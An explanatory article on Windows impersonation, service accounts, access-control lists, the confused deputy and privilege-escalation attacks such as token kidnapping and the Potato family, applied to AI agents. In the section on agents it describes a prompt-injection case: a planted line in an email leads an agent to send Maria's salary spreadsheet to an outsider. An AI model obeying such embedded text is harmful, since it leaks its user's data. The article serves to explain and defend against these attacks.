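# Impersonation and Service Accounts in Windows: Access-Control Lessons for AI Agents

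## Background: identities, access checks and AI agents

Access control determines which programs may read, change or delete which resources on a computer system. This is harder to decide when a program works for somebody else, as a file server does for the people whose documents it holds. Since the 1990s, Windows has offered such a server two arrangements. In the first, called impersonation, the server takes on the identity of the person it is serving, and the operating system judges each request as if that person had made it. In the second, the server keeps its own identity and decides what each person may access. The same choice now arises for programs that use large language models to read mail, edit files and place orders for their users.

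### How Windows checks access to a file

Windows identifies each user account and group by a security identifier (SID) rather than by name. The SID is a unique string of numbers that stays the same even if an administrator renames the account. Each file has a security descriptor, which contains the owner's SID and normally an access control list. Each entry in the list allows or denies one user or group, identified by its SID, certain rights such as reading or writing. Microsoft's full name for the list is the discretionary access control list (DACL), which distinguishes it from another list that governs auditing.

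The check also uses the requester's identity, which is stored in the Windows token. According to Microsoft's *How Access Tokens Work*, the Local Security Authority creates this kernel object when a user logs on. It contains the user's SID, the SIDs of the user's groups and a list of the user's privileges. Every program the user then starts gets a copy. (Microsoft calls it an "access token", which is easy to confuse with the web tokens described below.) Windows does not refresh the token after logon, so a user who joins a group must log off and on again before the membership counts. If an administrator removes a user from a group, the user keeps that membership in any session already open.

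A program requests specific rights when it opens a file. Microsoft's *Access-Checking* describes how Windows tracks them with a 32-bit "desired" mask, which has one bit for each right, and a "granted" mask that starts empty. Windows reads the access control list in order and skips any entry whose SID is not in the token. If an entry allows a right still in the desired mask, Windows moves that bit to the granted mask. If an entry denies a right still in the desired mask, the check ends and the program gets no rights. The check succeeds as soon as the desired mask is empty. If the list ends first, Windows refuses the whole request, including any rights already in the granted mask.

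Take a salary spreadsheet with this list:

| Entry | Type | Group | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny | Interns | Write |
| 2 | Allow | Staff | Read |
| 3 | Allow | Payroll | Write |

Maria belongs to the Staff and Payroll groups. Her spreadsheet program requests read and write access to a file. Windows skips the access-control entry that denies Interns because her token doesn't contain that group's SID. The Staff entry then grants read access, and the Payroll entry grants write access. The file opens because Windows combines the rights granted by separate entries.

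Tom belongs to all three groups. The same request from him fails at the Interns entry, so he cannot read the file either, even though Staff may. If his program had asked only to read, the ban on writing would not have applied and the file would have opened. Tom's request to read and write would also succeed if an administrator moved the Interns entry to the bottom, because Windows would have collected both rights before it reached the denial. Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works* also gives an example of why order matters, and Windows defines a preferred order of entries.

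Windows denies access by default. Microsoft's *Access Checks, part 2* stresses that users have no access unless their SIDs are granted it. A file with no access control list is open to everybody, however, while one with an empty list is closed to everybody. The owner of a file can always read and change its list, regardless of the entries.

Windows compares SIDs and rights, regardless of which program is making the request or why. This limitation matters as much for agents as what the check includes. Maria's spreadsheet program and a piece of malware that she started by accident present the same token and get the same result. Windows has several ways to give a program fewer rights than its user, and one of the older ones is the restricted token. A program can copy its token, add a list of "restricting" SIDs, and start another program with the result. Windows then runs the check twice, once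 with the ordinary SIDs and once with the restricting ones, and grants access only if both checks succeed. Microsoft's example is a browser that runs code from an untrusted web page with fewer rights than the person browsing. But somebody has to set this up, or the program gets all of its user's access.

Entries in an access control list are permissions, which apply to one object and are stored with it. A privilege is assigned to an account by an administrator and covers operations on the whole computer, such as shutting it down, loading a device driver or changing the clock. Microsoft's *Privileges* notes that privileges apply only on the local computer, so an account may have different privileges on different machines. Before carrying out a privileged operation, Windows checks the token to see whether the user holds the privilege and whether it is switched on. Most privileges are off by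 default, but a program can switch on a privilege that its token already contains, so the default protects against accidents more than against attackers.

Some privileges override permissions. O'Reilly's *Account Rights and Privileges*, an extract from the handbook *Windows Internals*, gives the example of an account that can bypass security checks to open files for backup. If Tom had that privilege, the salary spreadsheet's access list would be little protection against him, and an auditor who read only the access lists would miss that he could open the file.

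### Processes, threads and services

A process is a running program together with its memory and other resources. A thread is one line of execution inside a process, and the unit that the operating system schedules to run on a processor. A process has at least one thread, and a busy server process may have hundreds, all sharing the same memory.

Every process has a primary token, which describes the account it runs under. A thread normally has no token of its own, so Windows uses the process's primary token for its access checks. But a thread can also carry an impersonation token, which describes another party, usually a client of the server, and Windows then uses that token for the thread's access checks instead. One thread of a file server can therefore open a document as Maria while another opens one as Tom and the rest of the server runs under its own account. Microsoft writes that a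 service in this state "is" the client, "to some degree". The qualification is fair, because impersonation does not isolate the code that makes the request. The thread still shares memory with every other thread in the process, and its code can drop the impersonation token and return to the primary one.

A service is a program that Windows runs in the background with no person at the keyboard, such as a web server or a database. The primary token of an ordinary process identifies the person who started it. A service has no such person, so an administrator gives it a service account, which belongs to the program. Microsoft's *Service User Accounts* explains that the service control manager, the Windows component that starts services, logs on to this account much as a person would and attaches the resulting token to the new process. The service then has its own identity, and an administrator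 can put its SID in an access control list like any other user's.

If a service account's password expires, the logon fails and the service does not start, so administrators often create service accounts whose passwords never expire. Microsoft now recommends managed service accounts, whose passwords Windows manages, wherever a service can use one. Service accounts also differ widely in what they can do, so knowing that a program has its own account is not enough to tell how much access it has. The built-in Local System account counts as a member of the Administrators group, while Local Service and Network Service can do much less.

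### SSPI, GSSAPI and least privilege

Before a server can treat a request as Maria's, it has to establish that the request comes from Maria. Windows servers do this through the Security Support Provider Interface (SSPI), a set of functions that pass blocks of authentication data between client and server, so that neither program has to handle the details of the underlying protocol. Outside Windows, programs usually use the Generic Security Service API (GSSAPI), an internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Brezak (1999), writing for Microsoft in *SSPI/Kerberos Interoperability with GSSAPI*, explains that Windows 2000 implements SSPI and not GSSAPI, and that the two evolved in parallel towards different goals. Microsoft's *Security Support Provider Interface Architecture* therefore slightly oversimplifies when it calls SSPI the Windows implementation of GSSAPI. A client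 using one can still authenticate to a server using the other if the programmers pair up the right calls.

People usually contrast SSPI with GSSAPI by what the server can do once it knows who the client is. An SSPI server can call a function to impersonate the client. According to Microsoft's *ImpersonateSecurityContext function (sspi.h)*, this lets the server act as the client so that the system's own access controls apply. The server can thus take on the client's full privileges and leave the access checks to Windows. A GSSAPI server learns the client's name but stays in its own account, so its own code has to determine what the client may access.

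This is accurate about what the two interfaces provide on the server's own machine, but it overstates the difference between them in two ways. First, an SSPI server doesn't have to call the impersonation function; it can also stay in its own account. Second, GSSAPI also lets a client lend out its identity. *Generic Security Service Application Program Interface Version 2, Update 1* (Linn, 2000) allows a client to delegate its credentials to a server, which can then connect to other servers on the client's behalf. Depending on the underlying mechanism, the next server sees either the client alone or the first server acting for the client. The same difference in whether the intermediary is visible also arises with AI agents.

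GSSAPI delegation happens only if the client application explicitly requests it. The application must therefore determine which services to trust, but Hornquist Astrand and Hartman (2010) argue in *GSS-API* that a central authority is sometimes better placed to do this.

The principle of least privilege is the usual standard for judging such arrangements. Its classic statement is in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", in the wording reprinted for a university course in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017). Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. They add that it reduces the ways privileged programs can affect one another, and that it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine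 when somebody misuses a privilege.

The principle of least privilege is not enough to choose between the two kinds of server. Impersonation can reduce or expand what a server may do, depending on the client. While a powerful file server impersonates Tom, it cannot mistakenly open a file he isn't allowed to see, but a weak server that impersonates an administrator temporarily gains the administrator's access. A server that stays in its own account avoids that increase, but the account must be able to open every file that any client might legitimately want, and only the server's code prevents Tom from reading Maria's documents. If Tom can trick that code into using the server's authority for him, the server is what security researchers call a confused deputy.

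### AI agents and web tokens

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next steps towards a goal that a person has set. The model only produces text, which can include tool calls, structured requests for actions such as reading a file or sending a message. The software around the model carries out each request and feeds the result back to the model as more text. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. In Windows, the process that carries out the tool call has an access token, but the model does not. If Maria started that process, the token is hers.

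Suppose Maria asks an agent to summarise her mail, and one message contains a line saying to send the salary spreadsheet to an outside address. The model receives Maria's request and the stranger's message as parts of the same text, and it may act on the stranger's line as if it came from her. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. The access check doesn't prevent this, because Maria is allowed to read the spreadsheet and to send mail, so both tool calls pass. An attacker can also use hostile input to exploit bugs in an ordinary server, but the server's author at least decided in advance what it should do with a message. An agent is useful because it can handle messages without anyone having made that decision in advance.

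Agents do much of their work on online services, where Windows tokens don't work. There a program presents a web token, a string it typically obtains through OAuth, the standard that lets a person give a program access to an online account without sharing the password. Web tokens commonly carry scopes, which are named limits on what the program may do, such as read mail but not send it. Many web tokens work for anyone who has a copy, so a leaked one can give a stranger the same access as the program.

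The two kinds of token also carry different information. A Windows token mainly records who is acting, and the list on each file determines what that party may do with the file. A web token with scopes also records part of what its holder may do. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished list-oriented systems, in which each object has a list of authorised parties, from ticket-oriented ones, in which each party holds unforgeable tickets to particular objects. A scoped web token is closer to a ticket, though services generally check the user's own permissions as well, so a scope for reading files does not give access to a file that the user could not open. Maria could use scopes to limit the agent that summarises her mail. If she gave it a web token only for reading mail, the agent could not use that token to send anything, even if it followed instructions in the stranger's message.

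Saltzer and Schroeder call the party to which a system grants authority the principal, and they describe it as the unit of accountability. When Maria clicks a button in a spreadsheet program, she is the principal. The agent that sent her spreadsheet to a stranger also acted under her name, but on a request she never made and may never have seen. This raises the question of whose rights an access check should use when an agent acts for a person.

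## Two ways a server can serve its clients

When Maria opens a document on a Windows file server, the server reads the disk, but her Windows token stays on her computer. The server must therefore either obtain a second token for her or open the file under its own account. Programmers of Windows servers had to choose between these options long before anyone built an AI agent.

### Impersonation, step by step

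The login begins when Maria's program calls the SSPI function InitializeSecurityContext. According to Microsoft's *InitializeSecurityContextA function (sspi.h)*, this returns a block of data that the program passes to the server without interpreting it. Microsoft also calls this block a token, but it is only a message in the login exchange. The server gives the block to a matching function, AcceptSecurityContext, which may produce a reply for Maria's program to process. The exchange continues until both sides have what the underlying protocol requires. The server then has a context handle, a reference to the completed login. It can identify Maria, but it still has only its own rights.

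The login does not necessarily prove the server's identity to the client. Microsoft's *Context Requirements* lists mutual authentication as an option that a program can request during the exchange. Without it, only the client has to prove its identity, so Maria's program could be logging on to an impostor.

The server assigns a thread to Maria's request, and the thread calls ImpersonateSecurityContext with the handle. Windows creates an impersonation token for Maria and attaches it to that thread.

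Now the thread tries to open the salary spreadsheet. The thread carries a client token, so the kernel checks that token instead of the server's primary token, as Microsoft's reference page for driver developers, *SeQuerySubjectContextToken macro (ntifs.h)*, explains. The check then runs as it would on Maria's own computer, and the file opens. If the thread were impersonating Tom, the same request would fail at the Interns entry without the server's programmers having to write a rule about interns, even if the server's own account could open every file on the disk.

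When the thread has finished, it calls RevertSecurityContext and returns to the server's own identity. It has to do this before it writes to the server's log, which Maria has no right to open, and before it starts on another client's request. If it doesn't revert, it could handle Tom's request with Maria's rights.

The switch is usually too brief to notice, but Randy Turner recorded it in *What's in a Token (Part 2)* using Process Monitor, a tool that logs every access to a file. Turner opened the same text file on a Windows file server through its local path and through a network share. On the local path, the user's desktop program opened the file with the user's own token, while the file server opened it for the network share. The server runs as Local System, which can read everything on the machine, but the log entry showed that it was impersonating a user called Billy. If an administrator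 denied Billy access to the file, the denial would therefore apply on both routes.

Microsoft's *Impersonation Levels (Authorization)* lists several operations for which Windows uses the primary token even while a thread is impersonating a client. Any program that the thread starts runs under the server's account, so if a thread acting as Maria launched a program to convert her document to another format, the converter would have the server's rights. Windows also checks only the primary token for a few powerful privileges, including the one that lets a program act as part of the operating system. However, files that the thread creates normally belong to Maria.

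### The four impersonation levels

A client doesn't have to lend its whole identity. Windows defines four levels, which limit what a server can do with the client's token.

| Level | What the server can do |
|---|---|
| Anonymous | Neither identify the client nor act as the client |
| Identification | Read the client's identity, groups and privileges, but not act as the client |
| Impersonation | Act as the client on the server's own machine |
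| Delegation | Act as the client on other machines too |

The anonymous level has mattered little in practice. Microsoft's *Impersonation*, written for Windows 2000, notes that Windows had never supported it. Delegation requires additional settings because it lets a server use the client's identity elsewhere on the network.

Microsoft's *SECURITY_IMPERSONATION_LEVEL enumeration (winnt.h)* recommends the identification level for servers that manage their own objects, such as a database with its tables and views. The database can read Maria's groups from the token and apply its own rules to them, but it cannot use the token to open her files. In a demonstration program by Microsoft (2018), Windows denies access to a thread impersonating at this level even when it tries to open the token it is carrying.

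Maria does not choose the level, and she probably doesn't know it exists. The programmer who wrote her client software chooses it in the code, for instance by setting an option in the call to InitializeSecurityContext. If the programmer doesn't specify a level, the default is usually the impersonation level. Microsoft describes a successful impersonation as a sign that the client has agreed to let the server act as the client to some degree. That is true of the client program, but Maria herself may not have agreed.

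Sometimes the programmer's choice of level has no effect. A named pipe lets two programs exchange data much as if they were reading and writing a file. When the programs are on the same machine, the client can set the level as it opens the pipe. When they are on different machines, Microsoft explains, Windows ignores the client's setting and uses a setting on the server's account in the organisation's directory. If an administrator has enabled the server for delegation, the server gets the delegation level even when the client requested only identification.

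### The service-account model, step by step

*Building Secure ASP.NET Applications* (Meier, Mackman and colleagues, 2002), a Microsoft guide for web programmers, calls the alternative the "trusted subsystem" model. The server authenticates the user as before, maps the user to a role, checks whether that role permits the requested operation, and then accesses the data through its own fixed account.

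Suppose Maria wants to change a salary through a web application. The application gets her name from the login and finds in its own records that she is a payroll clerk. One of its rules allows payroll clerks to change salaries, so it sends the change to the database under its service account. The database then checks the access of the service account, which is allowed to change any salary. That check would also pass if the request had come from Tom, so only the application's rule stops him from changing salaries.

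These rules can cover operations that have no entry in an access control list. Microsoft's *Basic Scenarios for Securing Data in Multi-Tier Applications* describes a bank where managers, tellers and accountants may all use customer accounts, but the application determines what each group may do with them. For example, an application could limit how much money tellers can transfer. Windows can control whether a teller can write to a file, but it doesn't define a transfer as an operation.

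It makes sense for a database to do its own access checks for a similar reason. A database may keep thousands of people's records in a few large files, and an access control list on such a file cannot distinguish one person's record from another's. Meier and colleagues add that impersonation works well for files and other things that have their own access lists, but starts to fail when an application has to combine data from several databases or other programs.

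The reason most often given for using a service account is speed. Logging on to a database takes time, so applications keep a pool of open connections and use whichever is free. This works if every connection belongs to the same service account, but a connection opened as Maria cannot carry a request for Tom. If a hypothetical application had 2,000 users over a day and at most 30 requests in progress at any moment, 30 connections would be enough with a service account, while impersonation would require a separate login for each user. Microsoft's *Client Impersonation and Delegation* calls this "a very large roadblock to scaling well".

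A service account also means less administration, because the database needs permissions for one account instead of for every employee. It also keeps people from bypassing the application. If Maria had her own rights in the salary database, she could connect to it with another program and skip the application's rules. InformIT's *A .NET Developer's Guide to Windows Security* explains that with a traditional database such as SQL Server, only conventional measures such as a firewall can stop her. If the data is behind a web service instead, the application could present both its own credentials and Maria's. The web service would check that the application's credentials were valid and then use Maria's to decide what she could do. She could not connect on her own, because she would not have the application's credentials.

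But Meier and colleagues describe two drawbacks of using a service account. The database's own log shows the service account for every request, whoever made it. The application can pass along Maria's name for the record, but the database cannot verify it. The account also has broad access, so an attacker who takes over the application gets that access too. As a partial remedy, they describe giving the application one account for reading and another for reading and writing, and having it choose between them according to the user's role. InformIT recommends using the service account for routine requests and the client's own identity for sensitive ones.

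Meier and colleagues reported in 2002 that the vast majority of internet applications and large internal ones used the service-account model. *Configure Windows Authentication in ASP.NET Core*, by Anderson and Larkin, explains that Microsoft's current web framework, ASP.NET Core, does not implement impersonation and that applications handle all requests under their own identity. To have the application perform a single action as the user, a programmer must wrap that action in a special call.

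### The confused deputy

A server with broad rights can do harm even if no attacker takes it over. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

One of the programs on offer was a compiler, stored in a directory called SYSX. Users could give it the name of a file in which to put debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file called STAT in the same directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file in SYSX. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

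A user once gave BILL, the file that held the billing records, as the name of the file for the debugging output. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. When the compiler passed the name to the operating system, the system opened the file based on the compiler's rights, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds fault with each. The compiler could reject any file in SYSX, but some users might legitimately have files there, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. It could reject BILL by name, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff gave the compiler an additional right for an unrelated purpose.

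Hardy's diagnosis is that "the compiler serves two masters". It has some authority from the user who runs it and some from the company, and it cannot specify which to use when it opens a file. It was supposed to write the statistics with the company's authority and the debugging output with the user's, but the operating system accepted either authority for both.

Impersonation fixes this. Suppose the compiler were a Windows service that impersonated the user before opening the debugging file. Windows would check the user's token against the access control list on BILL and deny access, because a server impersonating a client can open only the files that client can open. The compiler would not need a list of forbidden names, since each sensitive file, including any added later, would have its own access control list. The compiler would return to its own identity to write its statistics.

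Hardy's colleagues built something very close to this, a system call to "switch hats" that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's. A request to open BILL with the user's authority would then fail, as it should. They soon found the call inadequate, because some of their applications needed more than two authorities and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files. The rules for opening a file were already so complicated that they required fourteen "ands" and "ors" when Hardy last wrote them down. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are much like the tickets Saltzer and Schroeder described. A capability both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so the compiler could not apply its own rights to that file by mistake.

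Hardy's objection is weaker for an ordinary file server, which needs only two identities at a time, its own and the current client's. But the programmer still has to make sure the server uses the right one each time it opens a file.

Microsoft's database program, SQL Server, later became a confused deputy through BULK INSERT, a command that loads a file into a table. Microsoft's *Importing Bulk Data by Using BULK INSERT or OPENROWSET(BULK...)* explains that, up to SQL Server 2000, the server read the file with its own rights. A user with permission to run the command could therefore name a file that only the server was allowed to read, then read its contents in the table. SQL Server 2005 began to use the user's rights instead if the user had logged on with a Windows account.

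Some people log on to SQL Server with a name and password that are valid only in SQL Server. As Microsoft's *Use BULK INSERT or OPENROWSET(BULK...) to import data to SQL Server* explains, nothing outside the database can authenticate such a login, so the server still reads the file under its own account. Impersonation works only if the client has an identity that the operating system can authenticate.

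### A file server in numbers

To compare the models, suppose a file server's disk holds 10,000 files. Of these, 9,000 are documents the server offers to its clients, 20 are the server's own settings and logs, and the other 980, such as backups, are open only to administrators. Tom may open 200 of the documents. Priya, an administrator, may open all 10,000 files.

In the service-account model, the server's account needs access to all 9,000 documents and its own 20 files, a total of 9,020. If the server impersonates its clients, its account needs only its own 20 files. But many real servers have much more access than they need. The Windows file server in Turner's demonstration impersonates its clients but runs as Local System, which in this example could open all 10,000 files. The table therefore has two columns for impersonation.

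The table shows how many files can be reached after each of three failures. In the first, a faulty access check in the server's own code approves every file Tom requests. The other two are takeovers, one while no client is connected and one while Priya is, in which an attacker runs code inside the server.

| Failure | Service account | Impersonation, limited account | Impersonation, Local System |
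|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty check, Tom connected | 9,020 | 200 | 200 |
| Takeover, nobody connected | 9,020 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Takeover, Priya connected | 9,020 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The faulty check is another case of the confused deputy problem. If the server uses a service account, the faulty check lets Tom open 8,820 files that he should not be able to open. If the server impersonates Tom, Windows checks his token itself, so he can open only the 200 files he already had access to, whichever account the server runs under.

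An attacker who takes over the server can skip its checks and act without impersonating anyone, so what the attacker can reach at first depends on the server's own account. Impersonation is a great improvement if that account has limited access, but no improvement if it is Local System.

When Priya connects to the server that runs under the limited account, the attacker can reach 10,000 files instead of 20, because the attacker can use her token. Under the service account, the attacker stays limited to 9,020 files only if her client connects at the identification level. If it connects at the default level, the attacker may be able to make the impersonation call that the server's programmers left out, and so reach all 10,000 files.

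InformIT points out that an attacker who controls an impersonating server has to wait for users to connect and can then use the access of each one. If Tom were the only client, the attacker could reach 220 files. After 30 clients with 200 different documents each, the total would be 6,020, and once Priya connected, the attacker could reach every file. Impersonation with a limited account therefore gives defenders time to notice the attack, but if they don't, the result is worse than with a service account. How much worse depends on how often administrators connect and on how valuable the administrators' 980 files are, which a file count does not show.

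Impersonation can raise or lower a server's rights. In the example, the server with the limited account can open 20 files as itself, 200 as Tom and 10,000 as Priya. The server that runs as Local System drops from 10,000 files to 200 when it impersonates Tom. Rights can change in either direction because Windows checks the client's token instead of the server's and does not require both to have access. The limited server therefore cannot open the 20 files it can open as itself while it impersonates Tom, and a Windows user of SQL Server can import a file that the SQL Server account has no permission to read.

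### Carrying on after a failed call

O'Reilly's *What Is Impersonation?* calls impersonation one of the most useful mechanisms in Windows security and also "fragile and easy to misuse". One common mistake is leaving out a single line of code.

*Impersonation Issues* (Howard, 2003) describes a service that runs as Local System. A user, Blake, connects to it through a named pipe and sends data for it to write to a file. The file's access control list gives administrators full control but lets ordinary users only read. The code calls a function to impersonate Blake, opens the file, writes the data and returns to its own identity. If the impersonation works, Windows refuses to open the file for writing, since Blake may only read it.

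The programmer did not check whether the impersonation call worked. If it fails, the thread has no client token, so Windows uses the primary token instead. That token belongs to Local System, which counts as an administrator, so the file opens and the service writes Blake's data to a file he has no right to change. The program doesn't crash or display an error, and it behaves correctly in any test where the impersonation call succeeds, so the programmer may never see the fault.

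The fix is to check the result of the call and stop if it failed. Microsoft likewise says that if the SSPI function fails, the server should not carry out any of the client's requests. MITRE's *CWE-273*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses almost the same code as an example of a program that tries to give up privileges without checking that it succeeded. MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as medium and notes that automated source-code analysis can find some instances.

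The damage from this mistake depends on the server's own account. In the invented example, a server that runs as Local System and continues after a failed call could open any of the 10,000 files for Tom, while one with a limited account could expose only its own 20. Giving an impersonating server few rights of its own limits the damage from both this mistake and a takeover.

Some failures block access instead of leaving the server with too much. Since Windows Server 2003, a program generally needs a specific privilege to impersonate other users. Howard explains that if a program without it makes the call, the call still appears to succeed, even if the program checks the result, but the token it gets is only at the identification level. When the thread tries to open a file, Windows refuses, so the application stops working instead of opening the file with the server's rights.

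## Restricting which programs may impersonate

A server can impersonate only the clients that connect to it, so an attacker who wants an administrator's rights can set up a server and try to get an administrator to connect. Suppose Tom persuades Priya, the administrator, to connect to a program he wrote that listens on a named pipe. If her client connects at the default level, Tom's program can impersonate her and open every file on the machine. It would use the same functions that a legitimate file server uses.

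On Windows 2000 up to Service Pack 3, a program needed no special right to impersonate a client, according to Microsoft's *Overview of the impersonate a client after authentication and the create global objects security settings*. Service Pack 4 introduced a privilege for impersonating clients, SeImpersonatePrivilege, which appears in the settings as "Impersonate a client after authentication". Microsoft also added it to Windows Server 2003 and later to Windows XP. Howard described the privilege as an extra layer of defence added "just in case", since an attacker who can persuade people to run a rogue program on their computer has already won.

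Some programs stopped working after the service pack because the accounts they ran under lacked the new privilege. Microsoft told administrators to find the account each program used and grant it the privilege. To check whether the missing privilege was the cause, an administrator could grant it to the Everyone group and try the program again. This grant also let Tom's program impersonate people again until the administrator reversed it.

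### Who holds the privilege

Microsoft's *Impersonate a client after authentication* lists Administrators, Local Service, Network Service and Service as the privilege's default holders. The Service group is by far the broadest, because Windows adds its SID to the token of every process that the service control manager starts, whichever account the process runs under. A newly installed service therefore holds the privilege even if it runs under a new account with almost no rights. Some servers that Windows starts through the Component Object Model (COM), its system for letting programs use each other's components, also hold it.

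A program can impersonate without the privilege in three cases. It can use a token that belongs to its own user, because that doesn't give it another user's identity. It can use a token it got by logging on with someone's name and password, since anyone with the password could log on as that person anyway. It can also use a token at the anonymous or identification level, because such a token does not let it open anything as the client. Microsoft concludes that ordinary users rarely need the privilege.

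The privilege therefore separates services from programs that people start. Tom's rogue program now gets only an identification-level token for Priya, but the same code would still work inside a service. Microsoft describes the remaining threat as an attacker who holds the privilege, creates a service and tricks a client into connecting to it. It recommends ensuring that only administrators and services hold the privilege, which stops Tom but not an attacker who has taken over a service.

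### What Windows Vista changed

Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 already restricted which programs may impersonate, years before Windows Vista, and the default allows every service to do so. The common account that Vista removed the danger by limiting impersonation to selected service accounts is therefore wrong about the date, and "selected" is misleading. Microsoft lists the same four default holders of the impersonation right for Vista and later versions up to Windows Server 2012 R2. A configuration rule for US defence systems running Windows Server 2025, *WN25-UR-000130*, still accepts those four and allows others if the vendor's documentation supports the need.

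The source cited for the claim, the Microsoft post *WS2008: Windows Service Hardening* (Marcho, 2008), does not mention selected accounts. It describes changes Microsoft made to limit the damage an attacker can do after taking over a service. *Services Hardening in Windows Vista* (Moses) traces part of the motivation for these changes to the Blaster worm of August 2003. Blaster exploited a flaw in the Windows service that handles remote procedure calls (RPC), a way for one program to run functions in another. The service ran as Local System, so the worm could do anything on the machines it infected. Many other services also ran as Local System, although they needed only a few of its privileges, and Windows offered no way to grant them only those.

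Vista let the developer or administrator of a service list the privileges it requires. Windows then removes all the others from the service's token. The list cannot add privileges, because Windows ignores any entry that the account does not already have. Moses reports that Microsoft cut back the privileges of all the services that came with Vista. The list is the only one of the changes that can stop a service from impersonating its clients, and only if it omits SeImpersonatePrivilege. James Forshaw, a Windows security researcher, later found a Windows service whose list contained only that privilege.

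Vista also allowed each service to have its own SID, even when several services share an account. Moses gives the example of an antivirus service that needs to update its virus signature files. If the service ran under Local Service on an older version of Windows, the access control list had to give Local Service access to the files, so every other service under that account could change them too. The alternative was a separate account, whose password somebody had to manage. On Vista, the list can give access to the antivirus service alone. Windows calculates the SID from the service's name, so no administrator has to assign it, and Microsoft's *Per-service SID* says the feature takes little effort to implement. But a new service doesn't get its own SID unless its developer or an administrator asks for one.

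Windows can also run several services in one process, which weakens the separation. The process has a single token containing the SIDs of all its services, so an attacker who takes over one service can use the SIDs of the others. Since a 2017 version of Windows 10, most services have run in separate processes on machines with more than 3.5 gigabytes of memory.

The last relevant change was the write-restricted token. It uses the double check of the older restricted token, but only when the service tries to write. The second check uses only the service's own SID, the SID of its logon session, Everyone, and a special group for write-restricted services. Microsoft's *Write-restricted token* gives the example of the Windows Firewall service, which runs under Local Service. It can write to its log folder because the folder's access control list names the firewall service. It can't write to a file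 that grants write access only to Local Service.

The per-service SID protects a service's files from other services, and the write-restricted token limits what the service can change in the rest of the system, but neither limits whose identity the service can take on.

### From token kidnapping to the Potato attacks

Security researchers were pointing out this gap before Vista was finished. In May 2006, Brian Walche of GentleSecurity warned on the Bugtraq mailing list that an attacker who took over any Windows service could become Local System, so moving services to weaker accounts did not reduce the risk as Microsoft had advertised. Walche's company sold software to block such attacks, but Litchfield (2006), in *Re: The Weakness of Windows Impersonation Model*, replied that he had described the same problem in database servers a year earlier. He expected Vista to address many of the issues.

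In another reply, Cesar Cerrudo (2006) added that a service could impersonate almost any account with a running process by forcing other processes to connect to it. This undermines the assumption behind the privilege, because an attacker who controls a service does not have to trick Priya into connecting if the service can make a part of Windows with more rights than hers connect instead.

Cerrudo presented a working attack he called token kidnapping at a conference in Dubai in March 2008. It let an attacker who controlled a service under the Network Service account become Local System. Microsoft's *Token Kidnapping* (2009) acknowledges that on Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, all processes under one account had full control over each other. Some services under Network Service handled requests from much more privileged clients, so an attacker who controlled another service under that account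 could take those clients' tokens.

Most home users were at little risk from this, because the attacker first needed to run code inside a service. *Service isolation explanation* (Ness, 2008) identified the customers who were at risk. For example, a web hosting company may run its customers' code inside Microsoft's web server, or a database administrator may have full control of SQL Server but no administrator rights on the machine it runs on. In both cases, someone may legitimately run code in a service without being trusted with the whole computer.

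Microsoft published workarounds in April 2008 and a fix a year later. According to Microsoft's *MS09-012* (2009), the fix closed four vulnerabilities and was "one of the most epic engineering efforts" the company had made for a security update. Engineers moved parts of Vista's service hardening back into Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, and testers ran more than 600,000 scenarios to find what the changes would break. Even so, Microsoft did not give every service on the older systems its own SID, partly because some applications would have stopped working. Other companies had to opt in to the new protection for their own services.

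Later attacks rely less on how services share an account and more on impersonation itself. Pierini, a consultant at the security company Semperis, traces them to an observation that Forshaw made in 2016. The tools for these attacks include RottenPotato, JuicyPotato and GodPotato, and are known together as the Potato family. In each, a service with few rights gets a more privileged part of Windows to authenticate to it, then impersonates that client. Windows allows this because the client has authenticated and the service holds the privilege to impersonate.

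Microsoft has closed some of the routes. *The Rise of Potatoes*, a 2021 conference talk by Cocomazzi, reported that RottenPotato and JuicyPotato no longer worked on the latest versions of Windows. It also described five replacements published between December 2019 and May 2020. One of them depended on the client's choice of impersonation level. Most of the Windows components it could reach connected at the identification level, which gave the attacker useless tokens. The technique worked only because at least one component connected at a higher level.

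In the invented file server example, these attacks mean that someone who takes over the impersonating server with the limited account no longer has to wait for Priya to connect. By making a Local System component connect, the attacker can go from 20 files to all 10,000 at once. The server that never impersonates anyone is also vulnerable by default because, as a service, it holds the privilege too. An attacker who takes it over can go from its 9,020 files to all 10,000.

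*Impersonation isn't dangerous*, a post by a Microsoft engineer, disputes that the privilege is to blame. It argues that clients are at risk if they let a less trusted program take on their full identity, but that a service able to impersonate them is not itself at risk. The post says a program running as Local System should assume that anything with fewer rights may be malicious, and should connect at the identification level. It also warns that services that stop impersonating may become confused deputies.

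The engineer is right about where the error lies, but that does little to help server administrators. The clients in the Potato attacks are mostly Windows components, which only Microsoft can rewrite. The argument is therefore reassuring only if Microsoft treats each such client as a flaw to fix.

### Microsoft's position on security boundaries

Microsoft decides whether to fix a flaw largely by whether the flaw crosses a "security boundary", its term for a separation between parts of a system with different levels of trust. Its published criteria for Windows list the boundaries it intends to defend with security updates, including those between users and between processes. The list includes no boundary between services, or between a service and Local System. Under the criteria, a component is not a boundary unless Microsoft has explicitly named it as one.

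The boundary between users only keeps out a user who lacks authorisation. A service with SeImpersonatePrivilege is authorised to act as its clients, so an attack that uses this privilege to turn Network Service into Local System does not cross that boundary. Pierini reports that Microsoft regards the abuse of a privilege that an account legitimately holds as a violation of a "safety boundary", and that it does not commit to patching such violations.

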